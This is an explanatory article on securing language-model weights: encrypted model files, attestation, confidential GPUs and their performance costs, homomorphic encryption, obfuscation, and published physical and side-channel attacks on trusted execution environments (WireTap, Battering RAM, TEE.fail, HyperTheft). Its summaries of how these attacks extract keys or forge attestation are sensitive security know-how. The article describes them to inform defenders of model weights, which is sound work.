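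1. It draws a fresh random key for each table and encrypts the table with it.
2. It encrypts all these table keys with a single master key and stores the results in the header.
3. It adds the conditions for using the model, for instance on which device or with which software.
4. It signs the header, so that nobody can loosen the conditions unnoticed.

Qwen3-32B, a model of about 60 gigabytes, has 707 tables, and the extra header data comes to 178 kilobytes. With two layers of keys, the owner can change the master key by re-encrypting 707 short keys instead of the whole model. But a customer who kept the old file and the old master key can still open that file.

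Zhu and colleagues designed the format to protect against a thief who has the files. They assume the server that hands out master keys is trustworthy and leave its protection to others.

CryptoTensors offers much less protection against a customer who has received the key. It needs only ordinary software, which decrypts each table on first use and keeps the unencrypted copy in memory, where the customer can copy it. Some of the conditions in the header are also weak, because the loading program checks them on the customer's own machine, and the customer can replace that program. Only the conditions that the key server checks avoid this problem.

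The format also lets owners encrypt only selected tables to save time. Zhu and colleagues suggest encrypting just the proprietary or fine-tuned parts, and in their test, encrypting a tenth of the tables added about 5% to the time needed to save the model. This seems a poor trade-off, because the attacks on models split between a trusted chip and a GPU showed how well a thief can replace the protected parts using a related public model.

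Full encryption slows only the loading of a model. With vLLM, a common program for serving language models, the encrypted Qwen3-32B took 112 seconds to load instead of 8, then generated text at the normal speed. Most of the delay came from copying data back and forth. For one 300-megabyte table, decryption took 0.055 seconds out of a total of 0.41. At that rate, decrypting the whole model would take about 12 seconds, so a better program could remove most of the delay.

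### How a machine proves what it runs

To keep the weights from the customer as well, the owner can release the key only to a TEE that runs approved software. The evidence for this comes from attestation, which Nvidia defines as "cryptographically verifying claims about hardware and software". It usually goes like this:

1. While the TEE starts, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software it loads. Changing one byte of the software changes the fingerprint.
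2. The processor signs a report containing the fingerprint, using a secret key that the manufacturer has certified.
3. The key server checks the signature and looks up the fingerprint in the owner's list of approved programs.
4. If both are in order, the server sends the master key in a form that only this TEE can decrypt.

The attestation report identifies a program but doesn't show that the program has no bugs. Approved software with a bug that lets users read its memory would still pass the check, because its fingerprint is on the approved list. The scheme also depends on the secret signing key staying inside the processor, since anyone who extracted it could sign a false report.

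### From encrypted file to answer

Suppose an owner wants to run a language model on a rented server with an Intel processor and Nvidia GPUs. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) shield a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the server, from the server's own operating system and operator. Nvidia's confidential computing mode extends the shield to the GPU. One start-up then looks like this:

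| Step | Weights |
|---|---|
| The owner trains the model and encrypts the file | **Plain** on the owner's machines |
| The file travels to the rented server and sits on its disk | Encrypted |
| The virtual machine and the GPU start and produce signed reports | Encrypted |
| The key server checks the reports and sends the master key | Encrypted, with the key now in the virtual machine |
| The virtual machine decrypts the tables | **Plain** inside the processor, encrypted in the server's memory chips |
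| The processor sends the tables to the GPU | Encrypted on the connection |
| The GPU multiplies with the weights | **Plain** inside the GPU |
| The user receives the answer | Not sent |

Even if the rented server is well protected, a thief who copies the model from one of the owner's own machines, such as a training cluster or a researcher's test server, gets unencrypted weights.

Zhu and colleagues have not yet demonstrated their format with a remote key server, which they leave for future work. The GPU probably protects weights in the memory inside its package by blocking outside access, not by encrypting them. Asad and Grunseid (2026) write in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory too, but the encryption they describe in detail covers only data and commands moving between the processor and the GPU, and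 data moving between GPUs.

### GPUs that shield the whole model

Nvidia introduced confidential computing with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and continued it in Blackwell, which includes the B200. With the whole model inside the protected hardware, the owner doesn't need to shuffle or mask anything. A thief who controls the server has no scrambled weights to compare with a related public model and no stream of masked numbers to analyse.

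In Protected PCIe, a mode for servers with several GPUs, the GPUs exchange data without encryption. *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, confirms that a physical attack could compromise this data, though one reply adds that equipment for reading Nvidia's proprietary links may be hard to obtain. By contrast, Asad and Grunseid's Blackwell server encrypted these links.

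Outsiders can check little of this for themselves, so a model owner who uses Nvidia's GPUs has to rely largely on the company's claims about them. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieces together how the system works from scattered documents and experiments. The researchers could modify only the GPU's kernel module, the one open-source component, and had to speculate about parts they could not reach. They reported their security findings to Nvidia. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), of IBM Research and Ohio State University, presented the analysis at the machine-learning conference MLSys and listed proprietary components and undocumented functions among the obstacles.

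### What the shield costs

Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on the same server with eight B200 GPUs, with and without protection. Protection did not slow the GPUs' arithmetic, and the delays came from communication.

Each command from the processor to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer, which adds up when software sends many small commands. When vLLM ran Qwen3.5-9B, generating one token for each of eight users took about 185 commands, so the step lengthened from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds. Recording the whole sequence of commands once and replaying it with a single command removes most of the delay. In a synthetic test, this cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

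GPUs that share a model also have to encrypt what they send each other, which reduced the speed of those links by 10% to 18%. Software can't remove this slowdown, but it can reduce the traffic, for example by spreading the model over four GPUs instead of eight.

Overall, protection reduced the amount of text or training per second as follows:

| Work on B200 GPUs | GPUs | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
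| Qwen3-8B, standard software, 64 requests at once | 1 | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, adapted software, up to 32 requests at once | 1 | under 1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights), adapted software | 4 | 1.5% |
| The same | 8 | about 3% |
| Training models of 41 to 43 billion weights | 8 | 10–13% |

The figures for MiniMax-M2.7 are for long answers. With answers of 256 tokens, the loss on eight GPUs was about 14%, because reading the prompt involves the most traffic between GPUs and takes up a larger share of the total time when the answer is short.

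Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably gains from low figures. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) report less favourable results in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, which tested a single H100 on Google Cloud for Anonym, a part of Mozilla. With protection on, users waited 22% longer for the first token from Mistral-7B and 28% longer from Qwen3-30B-A3B. Throughput fell by 15.0% and 17.5% respectively. The paper gives 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the lower, protected throughput. The larger model also reached its limit at 32 simultaneous requests instead of about 40. The paper recommends reserving 15% to 25% extra capacity.

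The two tests used different GPUs and software, so they don't contradict each other. An owner who installs standard software should expect a loss of 15% to 40%, and one who tunes it may get down to a few percent. Either is small compared with the thirteenfold slowdown that Saini and colleagues measured for a shuffling lock.

Loading is also slower. Asad and Grunseid measured transfers from processor to GPU at 3.5 gigabytes per second with protection and 51.6 without. At those speeds, a model with 72 billion weights at two bytes each would take 41 seconds to reach the GPU instead of 3, but this happens only once per start.

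None of these measurements tests whether the protection works. Asad and Grunseid assume it does, and Secure Boot, a safeguard against tampered start-up software, was turned off on the H100 server.

### Who can use it

Confidential GPUs are a solution for data centres. Mao and colleagues work on masked weights because, they note, most TEEs with large memories are in high-performance cloud processors, while phones and laptops still lack them. Saini and colleagues also mention limited availability. For a model that runs on a customer's phone, the choice is still between a slow TEE and a scrambling lock.

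Google Cloud offers the necessary hardware in virtual machines that combine an H100 GPU with Intel TDX. The machine type that Wang and colleagues used has only one GPU, which is enough for a model with 30 billion weights but not for the largest models.

Companies may not use trusted hardware for their own most valuable models. Zhu and colleagues say large organisations rely on private clouds, their own communication protocols, encrypted delivery and legal agreements. Intel's OpenVINO and Microsoft's Windows ML can run encrypted models, but each supports only certain file formats and depends on its own software. The cloud company CoreWeave encrypts model files in a format built for fast loading. All of these can protect a file on its way to a server, but encrypted delivery alone doesn't guarantee that the weights are protected in memory while the model runs.

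### Computing on encrypted weights

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust a chip, because it lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The owner could encrypt the weights, and any machine could run the model. The answer would also be encrypted, so only someone with the key could read it.

A toy version shows how this works and why it is slow. The secret key is the number 101. To encrypt a 0 or a 1, the owner adds a small random even number and a random multiple of 101:

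- 1 becomes 1 + 6 + 7×101 = 714.
- 0 becomes 0 + 4 + 5×101 = 509.

To decrypt, the owner divides by 101 and checks whether the remainder is odd or even. For 714 the remainder is 7, which is odd, so the answer is 1. For 509 it is 4, so the answer is 0.

Someone without the key can multiply the two encrypted numbers and get 363,426. The owner divides by 101, gets a remainder of 28, and reads it as 0 because it is even. This is correct, since 1 × 0 = 0. But the remainder has grown from 7 and 4 to 28. Another multiplication by 714 should make it 28 × 7 = 196, but that is more than 101, so the owner gets 95 instead. Because 95 is odd, the owner reads a 1 where the answer should still be 0.

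Practical schemes use far larger numbers, which leave room for more multiplications, and periodically shrink the remainders with a compute-heavy extra calculation. They also lack an efficient way to compute the functions a language model applies between multiplications, such as softmax and GELU.

Zhu and colleagues cite a 2024 measurement by de Castro and colleagues. A model with about 100 million weights, tiny by current standards, took several minutes per pass, even with GPUs doing the encrypted arithmetic. A language model needs one pass for every token it writes, so at three minutes per pass, a 100-token paragraph would take five hours.

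Secure multi-party computation, in which several computers each hold a share of the data that is meaningless on its own and calculate together, avoids some of this arithmetic. But the computers have to send each other so much data that this method is also hard to use with large language models.

### Programs that run but hide their contents

Cryptographers have also asked whether a program can be made public without revealing how it works. Ideally, someone with the code would learn no more than someone who could only send inputs and read the outputs. In 2001, Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can achieve this for every program. They constructed programs that reveal a secret when given, as input, code that behaves as they do. Anyone holding a disguised version of such a program can feed it to itself and get the secret, which someone limited to sending queries can't do. These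 programs are contrived, and the proof doesn't rule out hiding the weights of a neural network. Later work pursued a weaker goal, called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody should be able to tell which of them a disguised program came from. Sanjam Garg and colleagues proposed the first candidate method in 2013, and Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai proposed one based on well-studied assumptions in 2020. Such methods are far too slow for a language model, and they guarantee only that the disguise hides differences between equivalent programs, which may not be enough to hide the weights.

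A disguised model would still run for anyone who copied it, so hiding the weights would not stop theft on its own. The owner would have to build a key check into the program before disguising it, so that a thief couldn't find the check and remove it.

### Physical attacks on server TEEs

Encryption and attestation both assume that secrets stay inside the processor, and in 2025 three attacks undermined that assumption. Each required physical access to the server, to place a small circuit called an interposer between its processor and memory.

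| Attack | Affected servers | What the attackers obtained |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Protected data, including attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | For SGX, the ability to read and change protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with newer DDR5 memory | Attestation keys on Intel, signing keys on AMD |

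SEV-SNP is AMD's counterpart to TDX. The Hacker News (2025) reported that WireTap and TEE.fail only observe memory traffic, while Battering RAM also redirects it.

WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the fact that these servers always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same value. If a location can hold only "yes" or "no", an observer sees just two encrypted values and can notice every change between them without the key. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), older SGX chips for PCs did not have this weakness but could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel gave up the stronger method to protect up to a terabyte, which makes it possible to run whole language models in a TEE.

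Chuang and colleagues, at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik, built their device from second-hand equipment for under $1,000. Earlier work had estimated that such a setup would cost about $170,000. They extracted the key that underlies an Intel server's attestation reports, even though the server counted as fully trusted and up to date. They could then use the key to sign reports for software running without any protection.

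The attack also undermined attestation for Nvidia's GPUs, without tampering with the GPUs themselves. Chuang and colleagues presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own and passed the check while their programs ran outside any TEE. They demonstrated this with a programming notebook and a front end for a language model. They did not steal weights from a confidential GPU, but a key server that accepts any valid report would send the master key to a machine like theirs, and anyone with that key and the encrypted file can decrypt the model.

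The manufacturers answered that their products were never meant to stop such attacks. Intel said that WireTap and Battering RAM fall outside the protection its memory encryption offers, and that it would not register them as vulnerabilities. It kept to that position for DDR5 in its October 2025 announcement, *TEE.fail*. AMD ruled out a fix for the same reason in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel does say that an integrity-checking mode on some newer Xeon processors gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM.

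The researchers behind Battering RAM confirmed that no software or firmware update can fix it, according to SecurityWeek. Chuang and colleagues expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future, and write that Intel considers it impossible to change the memory encryption of existing processors through an update.

### Weights from encrypted memory

*CipherH*, by Deng, Li and colleagues, describes the ciphertext side channel, in which an attacker reads encrypted memory and learns from the values that repeat. The attacker can reach this memory physically or through software, for instance by controlling the program that manages a server's virtual machines. *CipherH* looks for programs that leak cryptographic keys this way.

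Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HyperTheft*, applied the idea to neural networks in AMD's TEEs. They used a hypernetwork, a network that generates another network's weights, to produce more than 8,000 sets of weights with test accuracies between 77% and 97%. Their attacker doesn't need to know the victim network's structure or have inputs that it accepts. The copies behave like the victim network, but their individual weights differ. Generating the billions of weights in a language model with a hypernetwork would be a much larger undertaking.

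AMD has since blocked the software attack on its Zen 5 server processors by hiding a protected virtual machine's encrypted memory from the software that manages the machine. TEE.fail showed that attackers with physical access can still read the same encrypted values from the wires between the processor and memory.

### Who has the machine and who controls the key

Physical attacks are a small risk for an owner who runs a model in its own guarded data centre, where a thief would have to get in and tamper with a server unnoticed. The risk is much greater if the server is in a customer's office, because the customer can open it at any time. The manufacturers leave physical security to whoever operates the machine, and here the operator may be a customer trying to steal the model.

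Ordinary attestation doesn't show who has the hardware or whether it is safe from tampering. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, proposes adding a verifiable statement of both. Chuang and colleagues suggest checking that a server is in a secure cloud, or accepting only particular processors in known locations. Intel notes that platform owners can already identify their machines by the certificates they hold. A model owner could use a key server that checks which machine is requesting the key as well as what software it runs. The server would then reject a forged report from a processor that is not on its list of accepted processors.

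The list of approved software becomes a target. An employee who can add to it could approve a program that writes the weights to a disk, and attestation would still succeed. Requiring several people to agree to each change would make this harder. It would also help to require this for access to the master key and to the unencrypted copies of the weights on the owner's training machines, because a thief who gets either one doesn't have to attack the chip.
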